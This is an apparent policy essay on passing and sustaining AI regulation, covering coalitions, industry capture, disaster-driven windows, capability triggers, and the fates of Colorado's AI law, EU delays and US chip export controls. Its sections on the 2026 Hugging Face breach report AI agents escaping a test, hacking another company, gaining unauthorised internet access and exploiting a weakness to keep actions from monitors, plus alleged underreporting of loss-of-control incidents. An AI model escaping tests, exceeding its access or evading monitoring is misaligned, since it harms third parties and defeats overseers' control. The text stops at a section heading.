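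Such a coalition can also block a bill more easily than pass one, because its members can oppose a bill together without agreeing on what it should contain. If the sponsor of an audit bill adds a limit on teenagers' use of chatbots, she may win the support of child-safety groups, but every company that makes a chatbot will oppose the bill, including many that her revenue threshold had exempted. She may do better to offer those groups help with a separate children's bill in exchange for their support, as long as each side trusts the other to follow through.

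### Whether industry support is a sign of capture

If the largest developers favour a rule, opponents will say the developers wrote it for themselves. Yandle and Stigler both give reasons to suspect this. According to PYMNTS, some groups that lobby states for tougher rules have support connected to Anthropic, and critics already accuse the company of seeking regulation that would handicap its competitors. Anthropic replies that its proposals apply to companies that earn more than $500 million a year and would not burden start-ups.

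Exempting companies below a threshold is a good answer to the objection that audits would drive small companies out, but it does not address competition among the companies above the threshold. If Anthropic already does most of what a law requires and a rival does not, the law costs the rival more. The advantage is small for a rule such as SB 53, since the major developers had already published safety frameworks before it passed. It would be much larger for a rule that required an expensive practice only one company had adopted.

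Capture can also weaken a rule or prevent it altogether. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. The experts were mainly worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily. Fifteen mentioned the industry's power to set the agenda, and 13 mentioned its advocacy. They gave these opinions before SB 53 and the super PACs, but later events have supported the fear of weak rules, since much of SB 1047 and the RAISE Act was lost before a governor signed anything.

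Companies can influence a rule by supplying the information behind it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) measures some of that supply, using 2,664 substantial comments that companies, universities, campaign groups and others sent to US federal agencies on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material, their comments should contain more of it than anyone else's.

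In comments of the same length, universities, government bodies, campaign groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research papers about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work, but when they did, about 64% of those citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review. Trade associations cited over three times as many legal sources as individual companies, so some companies may leave the formal argument to the associations that represent them.

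Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea that companies capture regulators through information. However, their study counts citations and does not measure whether agencies changed anything as a result. Earlier research they review found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Companies also have large advantages in lobbying, in the press and in testimony to Congress, where they don't have to cite sources. Those with direct access to officials may see less need to write well-referenced comments.

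The study also describes Yew and Judge's argument that technical claims about AI safety can steer governments towards voluntary standards that suit AI companies. On this view, a company can sincerely support safety and still end up with a rule that requires it to do little. They have in mind outcomes like the White House Accord, which no court can enforce.

A sponsor still need not refuse a company's support. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, whom Tran and colleagues cite, has argued that a match between a rule and what one group wanted does not prove capture, because the rule may also be what the public needed. DuPont and people worried about skin cancer both wanted limits on CFCs. A sponsor can learn more by looking at the clauses and asking what the company wanted changed, whether the change made the rule less effective, and whether the company would still support the bill without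 it. A request to exempt small rivals is evidence against the idea that the company wants to crush them. A request to drop the audits, or to replace the legal duty with a promise, is more worrying.

By that standard, SB 53 is an odd law for Anthropic to have sought for its own benefit, because it exposes developers that promise more to greater legal risk.

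## Choosing when to act and in what order

A coalition that cannot pass an audit bill this year may be able to pass it after an accident or an election, so a sponsor also has to decide when to try. While a technology is new, the companies that make it have little political power, but regulators do not know what to require of them. A few years later regulators know more, but the companies may be strong enough to block new rules.

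### The race between regulators and a growing industry

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes this problem as a race. He assumes that society learns what a technology does mostly by using it, so regulators learn faster when the industry grows faster. But growth also gives the industry political power. That power depends on how many voters work for the industry or do business with it, whether those voters live where they can affect elections, how much the public sympathises with the industry, and how much money it has. As the industry grows, regulators therefore learn more about which rule they need, but that rule becomes harder to adopt.

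Companies could tell regulators what they know about the dangers, but Callander cites his earlier work with Li, which found that regulators struggle to get this information from firms that hope to profit. He also expects the first companies in a market to lobby for standards that suit their own technology. Later companies would then have a reason to copy that technology, leaving other approaches, perhaps including safer ones, untried.

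Suppose a legislature can act now, in three years or in six:

| When it acts | Chance the bill passes | Chance it requires the right thing | Chance of a good law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| In three years | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| In six years | 15% | 90% | About 14% |

None of these options is attractive. One of Callander's remedies is to create an agency now and let it write the detailed rules once it knows more. In the example, this has a 60% chance of passing and a 90% chance of getting the rule right, so a 54% chance of both. A 30% risk that the industry captures the agency in the meantime would lower that to about 38%, which is still better than any row of the table. Callander argues that an agency is partly shielded because removing its powers requires a new law, which its defenders can filibuster. The legislature could also give the job to an existing agency, as long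 as it clearly names one, so that companies cannot seek out the friendliest.

His other remedy is to stop market power from turning into political power. A government might keep the companies with the most money separate from those with the most employees and public goodwill. If the two groups then lobbied against each other, officials would learn from both. This looks difficult for AI, because Google and Meta already train frontier models, employ many people and run popular services. Breaking them up would cost them far more than the audit bill would.

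Callander argues for his claim but does not test it. His main example is the cryptocurrency industry, which he describes as the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. The AI industry's power has grown in some ways and shrunk in others. It attracted $366 billion in venture capital to California in 2026 and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But in a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Regulators may therefore get a second chance if the public turns against the industry, even after it has grown rich.

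### Why proposals wait for disasters

The political scientist John Kingdon explained in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why chances to change policy are brief. He described three streams that mostly run separately: the problems people worry about, the proposals specialists have worked out, and political conditions such as the public mood and who holds office. A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change lets somebody join all three. It closes when attention moves on, officials feel they have done something, or the people in office change. Advocates rarely have time to draft a good proposal after the window opens.

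A focusing event, a sudden, visible harm that puts a neglected problem on the political agenda, can create an opportunity for new policy. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and found that the strength of this effect varied. Earthquakes led to more discussion of prevention in Congress than hurricanes did, partly because scientists and engineers had organised around earthquake safety and had proposals to offer. After hurricanes, Congress talked mostly about relief.

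The US drug amendments of 1962 are an example. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on drug prices in 1959, and in 1961 he introduced a bill requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked and to license their patents to competitors after three years. The industry fought it. By early summer 1962, the Senate Judiciary Committee had dropped the patent clause and weakened much of the rest.

On 15 July 1962 the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve a sedative called thalidomide. Women who took it early in pregnancy had given birth to thousands of children with severe defects, mostly in Europe. Americans also learned that the drug's US distributor had given millions of tablets to doctors for trials. Congress strengthened the pending drug bill and passed it unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it on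 10 October, 87 days after the article.

The amendments required companies to show that a drug was effective, although thalidomide was an effective sedative and the problem was that it was unsafe. That clause passed because Kefauver had already drafted it and held hearings on it. The law also made companies wait for the FDA's approval, whereas previously they could sell a drug if the agency did not object in time. The requirement to get patients' consent before trying experimental drugs on them owed much more to the scandal itself. Congress did not restore the patent clause, which threatened profits most directly and was unrelated to the birth defects.

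A disaster can also lead lawmakers to adopt a costly rule before they have fully considered critics' objections. Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and that patients had lost more than they gained. Other researchers attribute part of the decline to other causes because it began before 1962.

### After the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, and OpenAI's role became public the following week.

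Governments were already acting on frontier AI before 16 July. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes an order from President Trump that asked developers to submit models for government review, and export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public use until the government lifted the controls at the end of June. Starting the timeline on 16 July would therefore overstate the breach's effect.

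| Date in 2026 | Step | Under way before the disclosure? | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May | Illinois legislature finishes passing SB 315 | Yes | Large developers; audits from 2028 |
| Early June | Trump's order on reviewing models before release | Yes | No developer; voluntary |
| June | Export controls on two Anthropic models | Yes | Anthropic, for part of the month |
| 4 June | Federal discussion draft with audits and preemption | Yes | Nobody |
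| **16 July** | **Hugging Face discloses the breach** | | |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act introduced | Yes, as the June draft | Nobody unless it passes |
| By 23 July | House bill to let the government shut down risky models | Unclear | Nobody unless it passes |
| 3 September | House bill on security standards for AI agents | No | Nobody unless it passes |
| 9 September | California enacts SB 813 and AB 1405 | Yes, as bills from 2025 | Auditors |
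| 18 September | Governor Newsom orders faster action and new proposals | No | State agencies |
| 29 September | White House Accord | Unclear | Nobody, legally |
| 29 September | Advocacy group sues OpenAI | No | OpenAI, if a court agrees |
| 16 November | California's attorney general sues OpenAI | No | OpenAI, if a court agrees |
| 18 November | California publishes its experts' proposals | No | Nobody unless legislators act |

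By early December, none of the steps begun after the disclosure had put a new legal duty on frontier developers in general. The two lawsuits come closest, but they concern only OpenAI. An advocacy group wants an injunction to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). The attorney general also wants an injunction, along with civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents he alleges as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total about $400,000, though an order on how OpenAI tests its models could cost it far more.

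The two sides also disagree about whether the breach revealed a problem at one company or across the industry. The attorney general called it "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI", while the company replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified, as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A lawsuit may be enough if one careless company caused the breach, but the case for a general law is stronger if every laboratory has the same problem, as OpenAI's reply suggests.

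Ready-made proposals did well, as Kingdon would predict. In September, Newsom asked experts to study a "kill switch" for frontier models, much like the shutdown requirement in SB 1047, which he had vetoed. His order, State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), cites AI agents that had hacked other companies as one reason for acting. He also asked the experts about placing auditors inside AI laboratories and making companies report more kinds of incidents in which they lose control of a model. In November, the experts went further and recommended compulsory independent testing, power for the state to order an emergency shutdown, and limits on using AI to design AI. They also recommended cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

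California legislators could introduce bills based on these proposals from 7 December, but Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign or veto them. The governor's decision is the most important veto point in the state.

Congress moved more slowly on AI after Hugging Face's disclosure than it had on drugs in 1962. Kennedy signed the drug amendments less than three months after the thalidomide story, but 141 days after the disclosure, AP found no clear consensus on what a federal AI law should contain. Congress was faster in 1962 partly because Kefauver's bill had already been through years of hearings. The harm was also greater and easier to show. Thalidomide had injured thousands of children, whose photographs newspapers could print, while Hugging Face said the agents had reached only five customer datasets. Kennedy also wanted a law, whereas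 Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. Senators at a September hearing disagreed about whether slowing down would let China take the lead.

Political conditions may become more favorable to action in January, when Democrats take control of Congress. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus that plans to help write AI bills and respond quickly to future incidents. But by January, other events, including a spying scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia, will have drawn attention away from the breach for months, and nobody will be able to separate their effect from that of the breach.

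### Pauses the companies chose

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access on 20 September. It resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the pause lasted at most 11 days. In the earlier example, a new model brought in $6.5 billion a year. Delaying it by 11 days would cost about $196 million, nearly twice the loss at which a $10 million campaign against a bill would pay for itself.

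OpenAI chose to bear this cost, as Meta did when it delayed a model over safety and security concerns. A company that pauses voluntarily decides when the pause starts, what it covers and when it ends. It may also save money by avoiding a worse accident or a lawsuit. The pauses are therefore evidence that a short halt would not ruin a developer, but only weak evidence that the developer would let an outsider order one.

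Outsiders could not confirm that it was safe to resume, either. On 22 October the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

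### Starting light and tightening later

A sponsor who cannot wait for a disaster can pass a light rule first and use it to make a stricter one easier to pass. Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2018) argue in *Sequencing to ratchet up climate policy stringency* that early policies can remove obstacles to later ones, such as high costs, opposition from losers and a lack of capable institutions. For example, German subsidies for solar power helped make panels cheaper and created an industry with a reason to defend climate policy. These cases show that sequencing can work, but they come from Germany and California, two of the most ambitious governments on climate, so we can't infer from them how often it works.

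The passage of California's disclosure law, SB 53, and then Illinois's audit law partly fits this pattern. SB 53 made developers publish safety frameworks, so an auditor in Illinois will have something definite to check. But no sponsor planned the two laws as stages, and SB 53 did not build an agency or train auditors in Illinois. Illinois legislators borrowed a text and added to it, which is closer to one state imitating another.

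California's own laws are a better example. SB 813 and AB 1405 created a system for approving auditors without requiring developers to hire them, and Newsom's order sped it up. The state must publish its criteria for independent verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and begin registering auditors by 1 December 2027, a year before AB 1405 makes registration compulsory. Developers also have a small incentive to use these auditors, because an audit under SB 813 is relevant, though not decisive, if someone sues them over harm from a model, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The experts' proposal for compulsory testing would be the next step.

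Opponents can anticipate such steps. The Business Software Alliance opposed both bills because it thought separate California standards would add to a confusing mix of rules, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). That objection is reasonable even if the two laws never lead to stricter rules.

The opposing risk is that a weak first law prevents a stronger one. Legislators may feel they have dealt with the problem, and companies that have paid to comply with one standard may resist another. In the earlier example of a friendly legislature, a bill with compulsory audits had a 30% chance of passing, and a bill that required only a published safety plan had a 70% chance. If passing the plan raises the chance of audits afterwards to 60%, a sponsor who starts with the plan gets audits 42% of the time. If it lowers the chance to 20%, she gets them only 14% of the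 time, though she is still more likely to end up with some law than if she had started with audits. For a sponsor who mainly wants audits, starting with the plan is worthwhile only if audits have a better than 43% chance once the plan has passed.

New York's governor used SB 53 to weaken a stricter bill, while Illinois's legislators built on it by adding audits. Federal preemption like that in the July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop every state from going further in the areas it covers. A sponsor can write later requirements into the first law, with a start date, to reduce the risk of being blocked from adding them. Illinois did this with its audits, which start in 2028.

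### Rules that wait for a trigger

A legislature can also tie the stricter duty to an event. For example, it might require an auditor's approval only for models that can, in tests, break into well-defended computer systems without human help. Until a model can do that, the duty costs firms almost nothing. Agreeing on the response in advance may also help when progress is fast, because legislators who wait until they are convinced may underestimate it, as the International Energy Agency did with solar power. *Radical Optionality* describes how the agency predicted for over a decade that solar growth would level off or decline, while growth continued at roughly 25% a year.

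Companies may accept such a rule while they do not know whom it will bind. Suppose the first of five developers to cross the line will face a halt costing it $300 million, and each thinks it has a 20% chance of being first. Each then has an expected loss of $60 million, too little to justify a $10 million campaign against the rule, which pays only when the expected loss is at least $100 million. Each may also hope that the halt will fall on a rival. Once a company knows it will be first, it expects to lose the full $300 million and a campaign is worth the money, so the sponsor has to pass the law before then.

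Uncertainty had the opposite effect on the start-ups in the earlier example, which all objected to a compute threshold but had too little at stake to pay for a campaign. Uncertainty about a trigger therefore helps a sponsor more against large opponents than against small ones. It also helps less if one developer is clearly ahead, because a leader that puts its chance of being first at 60% expects to lose $180 million and will probably fight.

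According to Xinhua, OpenAI has asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" requirements. This suggests that at least one leading developer can accept such requirements in principle, though the request did not commit it to any particular threshold.

The emergency powers proposed in California and in the FRONTIER Act have stricter triggers. California's experts would let officials halt a model immediately if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. A developer could go to court, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked, and the order would end when the danger passed. These limits make the power easier to accept, but if officials must wait for imminent danger, they may act too late. Fathom (2026), which promotes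 independent verification, welcomed the FRONTIER Act but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier.

Economists have proposed testing as a way to act sooner. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) find that a tax on harm would not produce the best outcome, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each of them believes. In their model, the regulator does better by first deciding whether to release a system or test it in a restricted setting, then using any test results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. But the Hugging Face breach happened during a test, so testing the most capable models may itself need rules.

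A trigger also works only if someone notices that it has been reached. According to IBTimes UK, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested that claim. If it is right, a duty set to begin after the fiftieth public report, for example, would not yet have taken effect. A sponsor who relies on a trigger therefore needs compulsory testing and incident reporting to be in force beforehand.

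## Keeping the rule in force after it is enacted

A duty that takes effect only after a trigger may not bind anyone for years, and the companies it would burden can spend those years trying to get it removed. Companies have a similar reason to keep opposing any other costly duty after the vote, when most of the public has stopped watching.

Once a bill becomes law, the veto points that made it hard to pass also make it hard to repeal. Washington Monthly's *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020) adds that the public often comes to accept an existing law as permanent. But opponents can get much of what they want without a repeal by asking an agency for exceptions, a legislature for more time, or a higher level of government for help. A single friendly official can grant some of these requests.

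### Why some reforms last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik examines what happened to US reforms that Congress had adopted to benefit the general public, often against organised interests. He argues that the lasting ones broke up the old arrangement of agencies, firms and committees around a policy, and created firms with a reason to defend the new one.

Airline deregulation is his best example. When Congress opened the industry to competition in 1978, it also set a date for closing the Civil Aeronautics Board, the regulator that Stigler had used to illustrate his theory. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) recounts that the carriers that had benefited most from regulation then went bankrupt, new airlines appeared, and the industry invested in routes that suited open competition. Anyone who wanted the old rules back had no agency to lobby and fewer allies.

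The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but members of Congress still had the same reasons to grant new ones. By 2005 they had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code, many of which undid parts of the reform, according to Elaine Kamarck's review of Patashnik's book in Democracy. Patashnik calls this smothering, because the reform remains law while new policies defeat its purpose.

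He counted the acid rain allowances among the successes. Since the book appeared, court rulings and stricter pollution rules have made the allowances almost worthless, but sulphur dioxide emissions kept falling.

Once a company has invested in complying with a rule, it gains less from repeal. Suppose an audit law costs a developer $20 million at the start, for secure testing facilities and record-keeping, and $3 million a year after that, or $50 million over ten years. After the company has spent the first $20 million, repeal can save it only the other $30 million, and it may want its rivals to keep paying too. By contrast, a power to hold back new models would cost the developer as much in the law's tenth year as in its first, at $1.6 billion for each three-month hold in the earlier example. Resistance to audits should therefore fade with time, but resistance to holds probably will not.

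Most laws are at greatest risk when they are young. Patashnik said on a Niskanen Center podcast that a federal programme has a 4 to 5% chance of changing or ending in each of its first ten years, including a 1% chance of termination. At that rate, between 34% and 40% of programmes change or end within the decade. These figures come mainly from spending programmes, which have recipients to defend them. A rule for frontier developers has no such recipients, so it could be less durable. The audit bill also has two features that Patashnik lists as warning signs that a policy will not last: scattered beneficiaries and large losses for each person who pays.

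Patashnik and Weaver, in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* (2020), complain that analysts who consider politics at all usually ask only whether a policy can pass. But some evidence about whether a law will last is already available when it passes. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), cite research showing that Congress is more likely to amend a law that passed over strong opposition. If state legislatures behave the same way, this is encouraging for Illinois's SB 315, which met almost no opposition.

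Even a law that passes by a wide margin can be repealed soon afterward. Congress passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act by large majorities in 1988 and repealed it about a year later. The act added drug coverage for the elderly and charged the richest of them up to $800 extra. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the full $800, and even poorer people who stood to gain turned against it.

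Whether a policy needs to build its own support is disputed. *How long do policy changes matter*, which mainly covers US state referendums, finds no evidence that policies change people's minds. They seem to persist because people lose interest in them. This offers little reassurance about a rule that would cost a company $300 million, because that company will not lose interest.

### Colorado replaces its law before it starts

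In May 2024 Colorado enacted what its supporters called the first comprehensive AI law in the United States. It covered "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Companies that developed or used these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and those that used them also had to assess their effects. The act dealt with everyday decisions rather than catastrophes, and its costs fell on many employers, lenders and insurers as well as on AI companies.

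Governor Jared Polis publicly asked legislators to revisit Colorado's AI act before he signed it, according to The National Law Review's *Colorado's New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). The act was due to start on 1 February 2026. Legislators postponed it until June, as Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado's Repeal And Replacement Of Its Landmark AI* explains, and then adopted a replacement drafted by a working group that Polis had convened. He signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, so the original never took effect. The new law starts on 1 January 2027.

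The replacement drops the duty of care, the risk-management programme and the impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system will influence a decision about them, and explain an unfavourable result within 30 days. People can ask to correct wrong data and to have a human review the decision. Fines run up to $20,000 per violation, but only the state attorney general can enforce the law (The National Law Review, *Colorado's SB 26-189*, 2026). In some cases, a company gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act (The National Law Review, *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect*, 2026).

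People disagree about how much Colorado gave up. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* argues that the law remains substantial. It covers more financial and healthcare organisations, and companies can no longer use contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination onto one another. Companies may therefore keep doing risk assessments to protect themselves in court. One sponsor, quoted in Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, called the law "reasonable for businesses to comply with". Two years of reconsideration may have made the law better as well as cheaper to comply with.

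Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had challenged the original act in court, but Colorado replaced it before any judge ruled. The suits may have hastened the change, though Polis had doubts about the act two years before they were filed.

The long wait before the start date probably did more damage. The act was signed more than 20 months before its first start date. In that time companies could foresee the costs but had little reason to build systems they might never need, and no job applicant had yet received a protection she would miss. Patashnik and Zelizer describe the same weakness in the original Social Security programme, which began collecting payroll taxes in 1937 but was not due to pay retirement benefits until 1942. Congress rescued the programme by bringing the first payments forward to 1940.

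### Europe postpones its high-risk duties

The European Union kept most of the duties in its 2024 AI Act but delayed them. Rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Omnibus, a package of amendments, had moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The package took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. It also banned AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

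In July 2025 more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral AI, called for a two-year pause. They had a fair argument, because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards specifying how to comply. A legislature can grant a delay for such a reason without admitting that the rule was wrong, which makes delay much easier to obtain than repeal.

Delay also penalizes companies that prepared on time. If compliance costs €3 million a year, a firm that was ready in August 2026 will have spent €4 million more than a rival that waits for the new date. The firm that prepared may well wait next time, and then it will not make the early investment that Patashnik thinks protects a rule.

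The main duties for developers of general-purpose models matter more for catastrophic risk, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. A similar delay to those duties would add a risk that is easy to overlook. If a rule halves a yearly 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, postponing it by 16 months exposes the public to an extra risk of about 1 in 1,500.

### The federal government attacks state laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, proposed a statement that federal rules override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

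Neither step repeals any state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that a particular state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal law already in force. Butler's group maintains that neither the president nor the commission can displace state law on their own authority. At the end of November, it was still uncertain whether any court would rule before Congress legislated.

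The threat of losing federal money can deter a state even if the federal government never wins in court. A state that sees a 25% chance of losing $200 million has an expected loss of $50 million from keeping its AI law, plus the cost of defending it. States have responded very differently so far. Utah's bill died after the White House objected, while New York, Illinois and California all enacted AI laws after the order. The order also protects companies less securely than preemption by Congress would, because the next president can withdraw it and the state laws will still be in place.

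### Nvidia and the chip controls

US limits on selling AI chips to China have weakened mainly through licences and exceptions. They are also the clearest case of a measure whose cost falls largely on one company, since Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train frontier models. The Commerce Department imposed the limits in October 2022 to hold back China's military and its most advanced computing. It used powers Congress had already given it, which allowed it to impose the limits without a vote and later officials to relax them in the same way.

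The first rule restricted only chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the department removed connection speed as a criterion and tightened the limit on computing power. Nvidia then designed the H20, which stayed below the new limit. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well, and Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion loss on inventory and orders it could no longer use. Three months later, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied the president, the administration agreed to allow the sales, and it later asked for 15% of the revenue.

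In December 2025, after months of further lobbying by Huang, the administration said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much stronger chip one generation behind its Blackwell line. This time the government would take 25%. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. Tencent was to get 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. The Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies.

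None of the approved chips had shipped by that date, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. Chinese officials had discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025, so Beijing's reluctance may partly explain why the approved chips were not delivered. The number of licences would suggest that the controls had largely collapsed, even though this exception had led to no deliveries up to May.

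The payments give the government its own reason to grant exceptions. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, 880,000 chips would sell for $22 billion, and the government's 25% share would be $5.5 billion. Officials who refused the licences would give up more than Germany agreed to pay its lignite operators.

An exception can also be harder to reverse than the rule it weakens. According to *Executive Action That Lasts*, a president's action is harder to undo when carrying it out moves or alters government assets, as when officials acquired land for a border wall. The same reasoning applies to exported chips, even though they are private property, because the Commerce Department can cancel an export licence in a day but cannot recall chips already in a Shanghai data centre.

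### Congress tries to write the limits into law

Nvidia had also been lobbying Congress. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American buyers before selling abroad. Nvidia and the White House got it removed from the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Banks later told Huang at a hearing that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to stop him.

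Five million dollars is very little for a company in Nvidia's position. Its revenue in China was $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026, or $9.6 billion a year at that rate, from chips less advanced than its best. If half were profit, a $5 million campaign would pay for itself within a year by raising the chance of keeping the business by about a tenth of a percentage point.

The next attempt began in January 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to require licences for strong chips and ban exports of the strongest to countries such as China. David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, opposed it, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The bill, later known as the AI Overwatch Act, would also have let Congress block a licence by joint resolution, much as it can block an arms sale. But a president can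 veto a joint resolution, so Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to stop a sale he wanted, and it has never blocked an arms sale this way.

The Senate put a version of the act into its defence bill in July. In September Nvidia and its rival AMD asked the administration to get the chip provisions removed or changed, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*, which relays a Politico report. By then the Senate's text included two companion measures. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes them as the Chip Security Act, aimed at smuggling, and the Match Act, which would press allies to stop selling China chipmaking machines.

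In November, with Nvidia under scrutiny after a personal scandal involving Huang, House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the final defence bill. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed, agreed on 3 December. As of Eastland's report, leaders had not released the final package, and neither chamber had passed it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, and a president who wanted to stop the chip measures would have to veto the whole bill.

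Banks's proposal had been dropped from the same bill a year earlier, so attaching a measure to it does not guarantee passage. This time more people were watching, and Democrats had just won both chambers. Nvidia also had less to lose. It had already told investors to expect no revenue from China, so a ban threatened only sales it hoped to resume.

The equipment makers had more at stake. ASML, a Dutch firm whose machines print circuits onto silicon, expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. An earlier version of the Match Act would have barred such firms from servicing restricted machines already in China. The current version lets them do so with US permission, which gives them a new set of licences to lobby over.

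The main ban may also have an end date. Lau and colleagues described the November draft of the AI Overwatch Act as a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips, but Eastland describes a block on Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. If the final text contains the shorter period, Nvidia can time its next campaign to the ban's expiry.

### Whether the controls were a mistake

If the controls did more harm than good, the exceptions corrected an error. Nvidia and AMD argue that broad limits push China to develop its own chips faster while American companies lose the market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in 2025, saying its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years. Each sale Nvidia lost to Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, helped pay for a competitor's research. The Chinese developer DeepSeek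 also used the H800, the chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule, to train a model that rivalled American ones.

Supporters of the controls reply that China was subsidising its chip industry heavily long before 2022, and that DeepSeek's founder said the ban on advanced chips was his company's main problem. If Beijing discourages purchases even when Washington permits them, selling more chips will not keep China dependent on American suppliers.

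Both sides could be right about the effects. The controls may leave Chinese developers short of computing power now and also end China's need for American chips sooner. For example, they might halve Chinese developers' computing power until 2030 but let China match American chips in 2032 instead of 2036. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on which of those years are the most dangerous, and on whether slowing one country's developers makes a catastrophe less likely at all. Nvidia's financial interest is a reason to check its evidence, but it does not determine whether the controls are worthwhile.

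A trade group that included Nvidia had said that the chip tracking required by the proposed Chip Security Act was untested and might be technically infeasible. Days before the December hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies abroad to use its own software, which can report where chips are. The software may work less well with smugglers than with willing customers, but the announcement suggests that tracking is more practical than the group had claimed.

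### Designing a rule to last

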